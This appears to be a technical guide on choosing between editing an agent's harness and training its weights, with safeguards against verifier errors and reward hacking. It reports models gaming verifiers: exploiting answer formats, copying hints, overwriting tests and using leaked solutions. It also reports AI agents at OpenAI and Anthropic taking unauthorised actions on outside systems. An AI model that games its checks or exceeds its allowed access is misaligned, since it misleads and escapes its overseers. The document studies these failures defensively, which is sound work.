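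Without tests, the model had to pick the best of its own independent attempts, and its picks still beat editing a shared harness by almost five points. With tests, the gap in the middle column is 12 points, but that comparison favours independent attempts because they count as a success if any of the five passes, whereas the edited harness gets one new attempt. The gap is three points in the last column, which is a fairer comparison.

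In a separate experiment, the researchers edited the harness on 45 tasks, selected a version on ten more and tested it on the remaining 34. The average test score was 63.2% both before and after editing, though 34 tasks are too few to rule out a gain of several points. The researchers also used only one editing system, with its lookup of existing harnesses turned off. Still, the experiment found no sign of the large improvements that other papers report when they edit and test on the same tasks.

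The result was different for long games. ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent into small visual games without telling it the rules. Each game had its own harness, which was edited during play. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness, 59.3 when it could edit its memory, and 77.5 when it could also write tools and change other parts of the harness. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2 in the same three conditions. Each model had a budget of 2,000 actions in every condition. Some of the tools the models wrote compared successive frames or recorded routes through the game.

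Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that harness edits helped more in these games because the agents were far from the maximum score, had to adapt to unfamiliar rules and got detailed feedback. On Terminal-Bench, by contrast, a shell and a short prompt are enough for most of the tasks that the models can solve. The game experiment didn't test whether a harness edited for one game helps with another.

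### Harness edits can exploit the verifier

A self-improving loop can hack its reward even when the model's weights are frozen. *HarnessX*, by Chen, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), describes a case on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools. The verifier accepts an answer only if it exactly matches the stored one. In round 10, the loop added a tool and changed the prompt and settings, and accuracy rose from 74.8% to 79.6%. A review of the transcripts in the next round showed that the tool had fixed the searches on most of the newly solved tasks. On the others, the agent had skipped the search and exploited regularities in the answer format.

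The loop had approved this edit after one model compared the proposal with the transcripts and a fixed rule confirmed that no previously solved task now failed. Neither check could distinguish a real success from a formatting trick before the edited agent had run. The loop later limited the tool to questions whose answers it could confirm by a second search.

A harness edit can spread a shortcut faster than training, since one line in a prompt affects every task at once. Newly passing outputs are therefore worth auditing after every accepted edit, even if the loop never trains a model. A shortcut in a prompt is also easier to find and delete than one learned in the weights.

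### Changing the harness and the weights together

*HarnessX* also tests an alternative to SIA's sequence by changing both the harness and the weights in every round. The loop stores the transcripts and rewards from the agent's last four rounds of attempts and uses them to propose a harness edit and to train the model. It applies GRPO to all stored attempts at the same task, including those made with different versions of the harness. If an attempt with the new search tool succeeds and one with the old tool fails, training favours the model's choices in the successful attempt.

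This design largely avoids the problem of unequal attempts. Training reuses records from the harness search, so it needs extra compute for the weight updates but no extra agent runs.

| Benchmark, with Qwen3.5-9B | Best round, harness only | Best round, both | Last round, harness only | Last round, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, 103 tasks | 37.4% | 41.7% | 36.4% | 39.8% |
| WebShop, 100 tasks in a simulated shop | 49.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 50.0% |

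The gains in the best round are four or five tasks on each benchmark. The researchers measured them on the same tasks they used for editing and training, so the gains could come from better skills, a closer fit to those tasks, or both. Like SIA, the experiment didn't include weight training with a fixed harness. *HarnessX* argues that such training would hit a limit of its own, because a model can't practise with a tool its harness lacks. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

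Together, the two projects suggest that training can bring further gains after harness edits. They don't show how large those gains are on new tasks, or whether training works better after the edits, alongside them or without them.

### Deciding that progress has stalled

SIA trains the weights when harness editing stalls, but Hebbar and colleagues don't define a stall. *HarnessX* stops after three rounds in a row without an accepted edit. That rule is easy to apply, but it often stops too early. If each round has a 30% chance of producing a useful edit, three rounds in a row will produce none 34% of the time (0.7³). The chance falls to 12% for six rounds and about 4% for nine.

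Waiting for a new record score is also unreliable. Suppose an agent isn't improving and its score varies between reruns with a standard deviation of two points. On average, the best score from 15 rounds will be about 3.5 points above the agent's true level. Later rounds will then look like a plateau or a decline, even though nothing has changed.

A better definition starts with the smallest gain that would justify more editing. The engineer takes the current harness and the one from several rounds earlier and runs both on the same held-out tasks. For each task, the gain is the new success rate minus the old one. With an average gain g, a standard deviation s across tasks and n tasks, the upper 95% limit on the true gain is approximately

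g + 1.645 × s/√n.

Progress has stalled if this upper limit is below the smallest worthwhile gain. The harness is still improving if the lower limit, calculated with a minus sign instead of a plus sign, is above zero. If neither is true, the engineer needs more data.

For example, suppose the average gain on 100 tasks is one point and the standard deviation of the per-task change is 0.4, which is typical if about 16% of outcomes change. The standard error is then 4 points, and the upper limit is 1 + 1.645 × 4, or 7.6 points. If a five-point gain would be worth having, the engineer can't yet call this a stall. With the same average and standard deviation on 400 tasks, the upper limit is 4.3 points, so the engineer can call it a stall because the limit is below five.

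By this standard, many published experiments are too small to detect a stall. If the true gain is zero, a test needs about 100 tasks to have an 80% chance of confirming a stall when the smallest worthwhile gain is ten points, and about 400 when it is five points. It's better not to test after every round, because each extra test is another chance to declare a stall by mistake.

Even when a loop has really stalled, a different kind of harness editing may still help. In one *HarnessX* experiment, GPT-5.4 started at 73.8% on GAIA, and 15 rounds of edits to a single shared harness never beat that score. The score eventually fell to 49.5%, although the loop rejected any edit that broke a solved task. That rule can miss a large decline because the loop counted a task as solved if either of two attempts passed. An agent whose success rate on a task drops from 90% to 60% will still pass at least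 one of two attempts 84% of the time.

When the researchers kept separate harnesses for different groups of tasks, the same model reached 87.4%. A loop that trained weights at the first plateau would have missed this improvement. The 87.4% may be too high because the loop chose each group's harness using earlier results on the same tasks. However, the shared harness also benefited from repeated testing on those tasks.

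An engineer can look for this kind of false ceiling in the edit history. In another *HarnessX* run, the loop made mostly prompt edits for four rounds and gained less than one point per round. It also predicted which tasks each edit would fix, and the share of correct predictions fell from 80% to zero. This suggests that more prompt edits would have helped little, so the next step was to try a new tool or control structure. If those fail too, the engineer should recheck whether the verifier is rejecting successful attempts before considering training.

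### Criteria for choosing

The choice between harness edits and weight training should start with the kind of failure. Harness edits can repair tool errors and poor working habits, but they can't make up for every weakness in the model. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) let a fixed model edit its own harness for several text-based games. Progress rose by 39.3 points on BabyAI, a set of simple instruction-following tasks, and by 33.0 on Crafter, a survival game, but didn't rise at all on the much harder NetHack. Zhou attributes the NetHack result to the model's limited ability and a lack of useful feedback. If feedback is the problem, training on the same scores may also fail.

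Repeated sampling can make training unnecessary. If a model solves a task in 10% of attempts and a reliable verifier is available when the agent is in use, ten attempts will include at least one success about 65% of the time. If many attempts all fail, GRPO won't help either, and the agent needs new information or tools, worked examples to learn from, or a stronger model. A person should check the rare successes before training, because they may be shortcuts.

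The choice also depends on how many future tasks the system will face. For a single kernel or game, only the best result counts, so it makes sense to edit a harness for that one task or keep searching. A customer-service agent will face thousands of new requests, and a change has to work on those. A few dozen test tasks are too few to detect a modest general gain from either a harness edit or a weight update, so an engineer with no more than that should choose the cheaper and more reversible change.

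Whether editing the harness takes fewer runs than repeated attempts depends on how many tasks the agent will handle. In the Terminal-Bench comparison, five rounds on 89 tasks took 445 runs, not counting the work of writing the edits. Making five attempts instead of one adds four runs for every future task. If an edited harness matched the benefit of repeated attempts, it would therefore make up for those 445 runs after about 111 tasks. An edited harness that gives no benefit on new tasks, as in the held-out experiment, never makes up for the runs used to develop it.

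Edits can also change how many tokens each task uses. *HarnessX* used 107.8 million tokens to develop its separate harnesses for GAIA, but each task then needed about 83,000 fewer, so the savings would match the tokens used in the search after roughly 1,300 tasks. On ALFWorld, the edited harness used about 60% more tokens per task. Weight training adds the compute for the updates, a new round of safety tests and, under Wang and Qi's rule, a person's approval.

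If a harness edit and weight training look equally good, the harness edit is better because it is easier to undo and inspect. An engineer can read a diff of the harness code, but comparing two sets of weights reveals little about how the agent's behaviour changed.

Switching to a new model can erase the gains from either harness edits or weight training. An adapter works only with the model it was trained on. Harness code can run with another model, but Zhang and colleagues found that different models needed different edits. The engineer should therefore test the original and edited harnesses with both the old and the new model. Suppose the edits raised the old model's score from 40% to 52%, and the new model scores 60% with the original harness and 61% with the edited one. The edits now add one point instead of 12, so the simpler original may be the better harness.

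## Safeguards for weight updates

A bad weight update is harder to spot than a bad prompt edit, and it can change the agent's behaviour on tasks nobody thought to test. Several safeguards work only if the team sets them up before training starts.

### Saving the old model

Wang and Qi's undo experiment measured how much a saved copy matters when undoing an edit. When the loop wrote the undo itself, they hid the old prompt from their optimiser. This put the optimiser in the same position as a team that fine-tunes a model without keeping the old weights. The table gives the *restoration fidelity*, the share of tasks with the same outcome after the undo as before the edit.

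| Undo | Restoration fidelity | Same measure for an unchanged agent, run twice |
|---|---|---|
| Stored prompt | 95% | 95% |
| Rewritten undo, version 1 | 75% | 98% |
| Rewritten undo, version 2 | 83% | 98% |
| Rewritten undo, version 3 | 90% | 98% |

The three rewritten undos were very similar, so they are weak evidence about rewriting in general. The verifier also rejected all three, which means a loop that followed its decisions would have kept the edit that the undos were meant to reverse.

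Loading the old weights should restore behaviour as exactly as loading the stored prompt did, although Wang and Qi tested only prompts. The checkpoint should also record the agent harness version, because nobody has tested an old adapter under a newer harness. Restoring the checkpoint once before training and comparing the result with an ordinary rerun will show whether the saved copy works.

### Keeping some evidence out of training

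The held-out set needs two groups of tasks. The first resembles the training tasks and measures improvement. A habit learned on one task can spread to others, so the second group covers abilities and safety behaviour that training isn't supposed to change.

The team also needs a second verifier whose verdicts never enter the reward. It can score every output, while audits cover only a sample. In the logic-puzzle experiment by Helff and colleagues, a stricter verifier's scores levelled off while the training verifier's kept rising, which exposed the shortcut. The team needs this outside information because no monitor that reads only the training log can guarantee to detect shortcuts. If the team picks the best of 20 checkpoints by the second verifier's score, it also selects for that verifier's mistakes, so the final comparison should use the reference check.

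If the loop trains on saved transcripts, the data need their own check. Wang and Qi's language-model gate didn't account for imbalance in the training data until they replaced its general instruction with a numeric one, which capped the score at 0.10 if a single source task supplied more than half the examples. On identical inputs, the gate followed this limit in 30 of 30 runs, while the original wording never produced a score that low. A line of ordinary code could enforce the same limit without a language model.

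### A stopping rule

The team should write down in advance which results will stop the run, because a rising reward makes it tempting to explain away a bad audit. For the login agent, the team might decide to stop training if the share of hacked solutions on held-out tasks rises by ten percentage points or if the agent modifies a test file even once.

The rule also has to cover what happens when nobody responds. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced monitoring tools that alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model. If the teams can't resolve the alert in that time, the system pauses automatically, so an unanswered alert stops the work. Anthropic said it had built a similar tool.

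### Audits and a divergence alarm

During training, the reference check should go to a random sample of accepted outputs at regular checkpoints. Multiplying the acceptance rate by the share of audited outputs that are correct then estimates true correctness, leaving out any correct outputs that the verifier rejected. Suppose two checkpoints give these results:

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
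|---|---|---|
| Outputs the verifier accepts | 60% | 70% |
| Errors among 100 audited outputs | 20 | 35 |
| Estimated correctness | 48% | 45.5% |

The reward has risen by ten points while estimated correctness has fallen by 2.5. The standard error of that fall is about 4 points, so it could easily be chance, and confirming it would take roughly 1,000 audits at each checkpoint. The hacked share has risen by 15 points with a standard error of about 6, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

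An alarm on the hacked share will therefore often go off before an alarm on correctness. It should first trigger more auditing, because the hacked share can rise while correctness is still improving. The audits should use the same tasks each time and average the results over tasks. Otherwise, a change in which tasks the agent passes can look like growing use of a shortcut.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 20 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

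### Using audits to correct the training

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proposes *projected audit correction*, which adds a term to each weight update to discourage the shortcuts that audits find.

Let g be the direction in weight space that raises the verifier's acceptance rate fastest, and h the direction that raises the probability of audited shortcuts fastest. Subtracting a multiple of h would make those shortcuts rarer, but it could also make correct outputs rarer, because both depend on the same weights. The method therefore first removes the part of h that lies along g:

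h′ = h − (g·h / |g|²) g

weight update = g − λh′,

where λ sets the strength of the correction. Since h′ is at right angles to g, the correction doesn't change how fast the acceptance rate is rising at that moment. If the verifier accepts every correct output, any slowing in the growth of shortcuts therefore means an equal gain for correct outputs.

A model with two parameters shows the effect. Raising the first parameter by a small unit adds 3 to correct outputs and 1 to shortcuts. Raising the second by the same amount subtracts 1 from correct outputs and adds 1 to shortcuts, so the acceptance rate doesn't change. Then g = (4, 0), h = (1, 1) and h′ = (0, 1). The table gives the rates of change in arbitrary units.

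| Update | Correct outputs | Shortcuts | All accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | +12 | +4 | +16 |
| Unprojected, λ = 3 | +6 | −2 | +4 |
| Projected, λ = 6 | +18 | −2 | +16 |

The verifier's reward acts only on the first parameter, and the projected correction acts only on the second, which exchanges correct outputs for shortcuts. The correction must outweigh the verifier's effect, so shortcuts decline here only if λ is above 4. If h pointed in the same direction as g, h′ would be zero and the method would have no effect.

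The researchers also prove a limit on the hacked share q over time, assuming that the audits cover every shortcut the model produces:

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + (D / 4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt)).

D is the greatest pressure towards shortcuts from the verifier's reward, and κ measures how much of h remains after the projection. The starting share fades, but constant pressure can leave a remainder that is smaller when the correction is stronger. The bound applies only if D and κ hold throughout training.

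### The test on a small language model

The researchers tested the correction on Qwen2-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters. Each prompt gave six digits and a rule for replacing each with a pair of digits. The model had to write the resulting 12-digit answer, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt also contained a hint with the correct last two digits but a wrong beginning, so the model could always pass by copying the hint.

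Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on examples of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. Each reinforcement learning run lasted 20 rounds, with 16 outputs per round and no KL penalty. The figures for the trained models are averages over five runs, measured on test prompts.

| Training | Accepted by the verifier | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.5% | 30.5% |
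| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction, all accepted outputs audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| GRPO with unprojected correction, all accepted outputs audited | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| GRPO with unprojected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% |

The verifier gave nearly the same score to a model that was almost always wrong and one that was almost always right. Auditing a quarter of the accepted outputs cut the average number of audits per run from 293 to 72 and lowered correctness by only two points.

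The projection itself made little difference to the final result, but it helped earlier. After five rounds, correctness on a separate set of prompts was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it.

This test is favourable in several ways. The researchers had taught the model the shortcut, the task was artificial, and a program supplied perfect audit labels. The test prompts combined rules and inputs in new ways, but the rules had appeared in training. The comparison also omits a simpler alternative of setting the reward to zero whenever an audit finds a shortcut. With a quarter of accepted outputs audited, a shortcut would receive an average reward of 0.75 and a correct answer would receive 1, so training would already favour the correct answer.

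How audits select outputs matters as much as how many they check. In the language-model test, every accepted output had the same chance of being audited. When the audit sampled a quarter of them, the calculation counted each shortcut found four times to account for those outside the sample. In a test with a small neural network, the researchers audited a fixed set of outputs, and many shortcuts remained when that set was small. An audit that always skips long outputs would similarly miss the shortcuts in them.

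The correction should start when training does. If all eight attempts in a group pass and some are shortcuts, GRPO alone makes no update, but the correction can still separate the shortcuts from the correct answers. But if all eight are shortcuts, there is no correct answer to compare them with, even when every attempt is audited. At the 2.2% correctness that GRPO reached, only about 16% of groups would contain a correct answer.

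Larger runs would need a reference check that takes little human time. A run of 150 steps with 64 prompts per step and eight attempts per prompt produces 76,800 outputs. If the verifier accepts half of them, auditing a quarter of those by hand at five minutes each would take 800 hours. The method therefore suits a reference check that is automatic but too slow to run on every output, such as a long test suite. People could still audit enough outputs to run the alarm.

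### Limits on distance, and early stopping

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* turns a KL penalty's limit on how far the model can move into a limit on how much shortcuts can grow. For exact gradient training that starts at the reference model,

KL ≤ (1 − starting acceptance rate) / β

change in shortcut probability ≤ √(KL/2).

A login agent might start with 40% of its patches accepted. To guarantee that shortcuts rise by no more than five percentage points, KL divergence must stay at or below 0.005, which requires a penalty coefficient β of at least 120. With a penalty that strong, the acceptance rate rises only from 40.0% to 40.2% in the filter model of training. These formulas cover the worst case, and a much weaker penalty might be enough in practice. But an engineer can't find the right strength without knowing which outputs are shortcuts.

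Measuring KL during the run gives a more useful warning. At a KL of 0.02, the share of outputs that use a shortcut can't have risen by more than ten percentage points. This bound uses the divergence over whole outputs, so a per-token average has to be multiplied by the length of the output. A divergence of 0.001 per token over 1,000 tokens gives a KL of 1, which raises the bound to 71 points, too loose to be much use. For agents that write long outputs, a KL limit can slow the drift towards a shortcut but can't replace audits.

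Early stopping keeps a checkpoint from before correctness began to fall. Of the three bandit runs, it would have suited only the one that started with a hacked share of 30%, where correctness rose before it fell. In the run that started at 10%, it would have lost progress, and in the run that started at 50%, the best checkpoint was the untrained model. Only audited correctness could have shown when to stop. A model stopped at peak correctness also keeps any shortcuts it uses at that point.

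### Promotion on a lower confidence bound

After training, the new model should replace the old one only if its gain is larger than chance would explain. Wang and Qi recommend judging a candidate by the lower limit of its confidence interval instead of its best score. The candidate passes if the lower limit of its gain on held-out tasks, calculated as in the test for a stall (g − 1.645 × s/√n), is above zero.

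If the standard deviation s across tasks is 0.4, a five-point gain on 100 tasks has a lower limit of −1.6 points, so the old model stays. With 400 tasks, the lower limit for the same gain rises to +1.7 points, so the new model passes.

The bound has to be computed on tasks that weren't used for selection. Wang and Qi found a 20-point gap between scores on selection and held-out tasks in their airline experiment. They attribute about 11 points to picking the candidate that happened to score best, and about 9 to selection tasks that were easier for every candidate. A lower bound can correct for the first effect, but only fresh tasks can remove the second. Neither effect was statistically significant, and they haven't yet tested the two remedies.

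The lower bound should also use the reference check's results, not the verifier's acceptance rate. In the digit experiment, GRPO raised the acceptance rate from 69.5% to 99.4% while correctness fell to 2.2%. Using a lower bound on the acceptance rate would have led to promoting that model.

A similar test can protect abilities that training wasn't meant to change. The team might require the lower limit for the change in score to be above −2 points on tasks that measure those abilities. With s = 0.4, passing this test takes about 1,100 tasks even if the measured change is zero.

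### Gates that allow repeated looks

A 95% limit is valid for one planned test. A loop that tests a new candidate every day, or adds tasks until the result looks good, will eventually admit a useless change by chance. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), from JPMorgan Chase, describes SEA, an architecture whose gate uses *anytime-valid* statistics. These keep their stated error rate however often the loop checks the results.

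The gate runs the old and new versions on the same tasks with matching random seeds. It calculates a lower limit on the average gain that is valid at every sample size at once, and admits the change if

lower limit − ε × shift in scores ≥ −tolerance.

The shift measures how far the change moved the whole distribution of scores, and ε is an estimate of how strongly an agent's changes affect the situations it later meets. If the tolerance is above zero, the gate can admit a change that makes the agent slightly worse, so a team that wants evidence of improvement has to set the tolerance to zero.

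SEA also divides one error budget, δ, among an unlimited number of tests. Test number k may use

δ / (3.39 × k × ln²(k + 1)).

With a total budget of 5%, the first test gets 3.1%, the second 0.6% and the tenth about 0.03%. The total stays within 5% however many tests follow, but the shrinking shares mean that later candidates need much stronger evidence.

This protection requires many tasks. If the new version can gain or lose the full score on any task, with no assumption about how often that happens, SEA's formula gives a margin of about 16 points on 400 tasks at a 5% error rate. The single planned test above had a margin of 3.3 points, partly because it used the observed spread between tasks. Certifying a five-point gain with SEA's formula would take around 4,300 tasks.

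SEA's forgetting check has the same difficulty. It reruns saved tasks from earlier rounds and blocks an update that may have made the agent worse at them. With 20 saved tasks, a 5% error rate and 100 rounds, its margin is at least 39 points, so a limit on forgetting below 39 points would block every update. With 1,000 saved tasks, the margin falls to about 5.5 points.

The researchers left the promotion gate out of their live coding runs because it took too long. In single runs on 52 tasks, SEA's other mechanisms raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. The worst-case margin for that many tasks is about 45 points, so the gate could not have certified either gain. The runs trained only the probabilities with which the agent picked among short strategy instructions, not any model weights. The paper leaves open whether the error guarantee still holds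 when the agent proposes its own changes.

### When a person has to sign off

Wang and Qi's rule lets a change go live without human involvement only if the platform has kept the old version and the measured verifier strength reaches a set minimum. Both conditions are needed because even a strong verifier makes occasional mistakes, which would be permanent without a saved copy, and with a weak verifier the loop would keep installing and removing bad changes, even if rollback were easy.

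To set the verifier's minimum strength, Wang and Qi suggest first deciding how much performance the team can accept losing from a bad choice. The team then measures that loss with verifiers of different strengths and picks the weakest one whose upper confidence limit on the loss is within that amount. This works only if the candidate changes differ enough in quality for a bad choice to matter, which they did not in either of Wang and Qi's test domains.

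On their platform, weight updates meet the first condition but fail the second, because a learned judge verifies them, and that kind of judge had failed without an error message. Human sign-off is therefore there to guard against verifier failure, not because weights are hard to restore.

For now, it is safer to read the rule as still requiring a person, though read literally it would let a platform with a well-measured verifier train and deploy weights unattended. No experiment yet supports unattended weight updates. Wang and Qi tested only prompt edits, and they wrote the rule after building the one platform they applied it to. Training can also teach a model to exploit errors that were absent when the verifier was measured.

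That person needs more than a score. Other safety-critical industries usually use a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For a weight update, a short version could set out the audit results, the lower bound on held-out tasks, the remaining failures and how to restore the old model.

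### Staged release and rollback

Restoring the old model doesn't reverse what the new one did while it was live. Wang and Qi call the share of tasks whose outcome changes during deployment the *blast radius*. They deployed four approved prompt edits, one at a time, on 50 airline tasks, but lost the test runs for one of them. The other three changed the outcomes of 24%, 28% and 24% of tasks. Subtracting the variation between ordinary reruns leaves an average of 17%, with a 95% interval from 8% to 27%.

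The average pass rate barely changed, because 20 outcomes went from pass to fail and 18 from fail to pass. Developers should therefore compare outcomes task by task before a release. The 17% is a minimum, since it covers only the tasks tested.

A staged release limits the number of people affected by a bad update. If an update alters 17% of outcomes and the service handles 10,000 requests a day, full deployment changes 1,700 outcomes on the first day, while sending the new model 1% of requests changes 17. But a small release can miss rare failures. If the model does something harmful once in 1,000 requests, a trial of 100 requests has about a 10% chance of revealing it, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 requests. Each stage should therefore last for a set number of requests rather than days.

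Wang and Qi recommend tracking side effects such as refunds at the point where the agent calls a tool, so that staff can find and correct them after a rollback. Transcripts from the withdrawn model should also stay out of the next training set until someone has checked them, because training on them may reintroduce the same fault in the restored model.

### Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

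Both companies stopped some training in the summer of 2026 after their agents took unauthorised actions on real computer systems. Fortune reports that both named their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem. An environment is the set of tasks, tools and scoring in which a model trains. Restoring an earlier checkpoint would not have been enough, because the restored model could have learned the same behaviour from the same environment.

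Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside systems. The models were running without cyber safeguards for a security test, and an error in a third party's setup let them reach the internet. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company paused higher-risk training environments for unreleased models for several weeks. By the end of August, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some of those environments were still paused.

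Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a faulty security challenge that cannot be solved within the rules. The challenge works like a known-bad control, because any model that solves it must have broken the rules. The company is also repairing or removing environments that reward misaligned behaviour. It expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models improve.

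OpenAI restarted training in stages. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused training for two weeks after the hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI kept many workloads paused until they met a stricter security standard and moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. Experts told Fortune that computing for the investigation alone had probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

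OpenAI also extended its monitoring of the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Such a monitor is a second verifier, so its outputs should not be part of the reward. Training on them would reward the model for reasoning that the monitor classifies as harmless, regardless of what the model does next.

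## The decision rule applied from start to finish

The full rule has nine steps, and after every repair the engineer returns to step 1 to get a new baseline. The order of the steps and the parts marked as a synthesis combine findings from several sources, none of which states them as a rule.

1. Rerun the unchanged agent. If the reruns differ by as much as the problem under investigation, collect more runs before repairing anything. When Wang and Qi did this, 8% of outcomes changed without any edit.
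2. Submit known-good and known-bad solutions, and count the runs that ended without a verdict. If a good solution fails, a bad one passes or many runs crash, find the fault and repair it before working on the agent. For tasks that no attempt solved, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes judges that look for unclear requirements, broken environments and grading faults as well as real difficulty.
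3. Apply the reference check to random samples of passes and failures, and calculate both error rates. If nobody can do this, a person has to approve every change. The labels have to come from outside the training record, which cannot reveal accepted errors, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves.
4. Group the accepted errors by cause. If the agent already uses one shortcut that works on many tasks, repair the verifier. If the errors are rare and scattered, continue. The first half follows *Wrong the Same Way*, while the permission to continue is a synthesis of the noise experiments.
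5. Edit the agent harness, and keep an edit only if the lower limit of its gain on held-out tasks is above zero. Continue until the gains stall, which is when Hebbar and colleagues' system turns to the weights.
6. Give the model many attempts at the tasks it still fails (synthesis). If some attempts succeed and a person confirms that they are genuine, training has something to reinforce. If none succeed, the agent needs better tools, more information or a stronger model, because GRPO learns nothing from a group that always fails.
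7. Run a short pilot of the training, audit it and discard the weights (synthesis). If the hacked share rises, go back to step 4. If most groups produce no update, change the tasks or use a verifier that separates good outputs from better ones.
8. Train with a saved checkpoint, regular audits and a stopping rule written in advance. If an audit triggers the rule, stop and find out when the hacked share began to rise.
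9. Promote the new weights only if the reference check puts the lower limit of the gain above zero and a person approves, as Wang and Qi require. Otherwise keep the old ones.

Step 5 works better if the loop can try an edit before submitting it. Wang and colleagues tested an optimiser that rewrote its own tools as well as the agent's harness. Without trial runs, none of its harnesses beat the original on validation tasks. When it could first try a draft harness on a training task, test accuracy rose from about 34% to 41%. Trial runs added less than one percentage point for an optimiser whose own tools stayed fixed. Each result comes from one run of the loop.

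### A coding agent that passes 210 of 500 tasks

A hypothetical coding agent passes 210 of 500 tasks, so its reported score is 42%. A reviewer applies the reference check to 100 failures and 50 passes chosen at random.

| Finding | In the sample | Estimate for all 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Failure: crashed run | 18 of 100 | 52 |
| Failure: valid solution rejected | 22 of 100 | 64 |
| Failure: tool or parsing fault | 25 of 100 | 72 |
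| Failure: real error of reasoning | 35 of 100 | 102 |
| Pass: correct | 44 of 50 | 185 |
| Pass: wrong | 6 of 50 | 25 |

The estimated true solve rate adds the correct passes to the valid solutions that the verifier rejected:

(210 × 44/50 + 290 × 22/100) / 500 = 49.7%.

The standard error is about 2.6 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 45% to 55% for these 500 runs. For new tasks of the same kind, the interval widens to about 43% to 56%. Both intervals assume the reviewer made no mistakes.

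The 50% also counts every crashed run as unsolved. Among the roughly 448 runs that finished, the agent solved about 56%.

With crashes excluded, the verifier accepts 13% of wrong outputs and rejects 26% of right ones, which gives a Youden's index of about 0.62. The reported score is only eight points too low because the two kinds of error partly cancel.

Reasoning errors are the largest group, but training should wait because 40 of the 100 sampled failures were crashes or wrong verdicts, and training on those would teach the model nothing useful. The engineer fixes the crashes first. There are fewer crashes than wrongly rejected solutions, but nobody can measure the verifier on the outputs of the crashed runs until those runs finish. The fix may be as simple as a longer time limit.

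Suppose the engineer fixes the crashes and the agent does as well on those tasks as on the others. The reported score rises to 47% and the true rate to 56%.

The engineer repairs the verifier next. Most of the 22 rejected solutions failed because the tests expected a particular error message, so the engineer loosens those tests. The six wrong solutions that the verifier accepted each missed a different edge case, so the engineer adds hidden tests for those cases.

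Loosening a verifier can easily let in too many errors. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which trains models to write olympiad proofs, tested a panel of model judges on 300 proofs. Lowering the acceptance threshold to 14 favourable judgements out of 16 raised the false-accept rate from about 1% to 17%, and the panel accepted one more incorrect proof for every additional correct one. The set contained many difficult cases, so the rates would differ on ordinary proofs.

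The engineer therefore tests the repaired verifier for both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) gives a simple way to do this, using pairs made up of a correct run and a copy of it with a harmful edit. The repaired verifier must fail the edited run and still pass the correct one. In the invented case, the engineer then checks the verifier against fresh labels and finds that it accepts 4% of wrong outputs and rejects 6% of right ones.

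| Stage | Reported score | True solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 42% | 50% |
| Crashes repaired | 47% | 56% |
| Verifier repaired | 54% | 56% |
| Agent harness edited | 61% | 63% |
| Weights updated | 66% | 69% |

The first two repairs raise the reported score by 12 points, to 54%, without changing the agent, so the harness edits have to be compared with that score.

The engineer next addresses the tool and parsing faults. Edits to the patch format and the shell raise the solve rate by seven points on 400 held-out tasks. With a standard deviation of 0.4 across tasks, the lower limit of the gain is 3.7 points, so the engineer keeps them. Four more rounds of edits add half a point. The upper limit of that gain is 3.8 points, below the engineer's five-point minimum for a gain worth pursuing, so harness editing has stalled.

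The model then attempts the remaining failed tasks many times and sometimes solves them without a shortcut. Shortcut use does not grow in a pilot, so the engineer saves a checkpoint and trains. The reference check shows a gain of six points (lower limit 2.7) on 400 held-out tasks that played no part in choosing the harness edits or the checkpoint. Audits find no rise in the hacked share, and a person approves the update for a staged release.

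### Four changes to the case

**Suppose all six accepted errors came from overwriting the test file.** The estimated solve rate is still 50%, but the order of repairs changes. Fixing this shortcut now comes before fixing the rejected solutions, even though those affect more tasks, and no weight training can start until the verifier blocks the shortcut. Six errors are enough to justify this, because if only 60% of all accepted errors had this cause, a random sample of six would all share it less than 5% of the time.

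*Maco-RL* (2026) reports a real case of this kind. In an early training run, models found copies of the reference solution in places such as the version history and package caches. This happened in 12% of all attempts in one coding environment, but those attempts made up 43% of the rewarded ones. An audit of all attempts would therefore have made the problem look much smaller than an audit of the rewarded ones. The developers removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files.

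If the model makes 64 attempts at each task where its reasoning failed and solves none of them, those tasks should stay out of the training set. Training on them would waste compute, and if the verifier accepts a shortcut on them, training can reinforce only the shortcut.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tested this with a one-billion-parameter model. The model wrote short texts that had to meet nine stated requirements, and it also got an undisclosed reward for using a certain word. When it earned partial credit for each requirement, the hidden word took 58 steps to appear in half the texts. When it earned credit only for meeting all nine, which it almost never managed, the word took 38 steps. Very easy tasks also sped up the hack, to 47 and 51 steps, because the model had nothing left to gain from the stated requirements.

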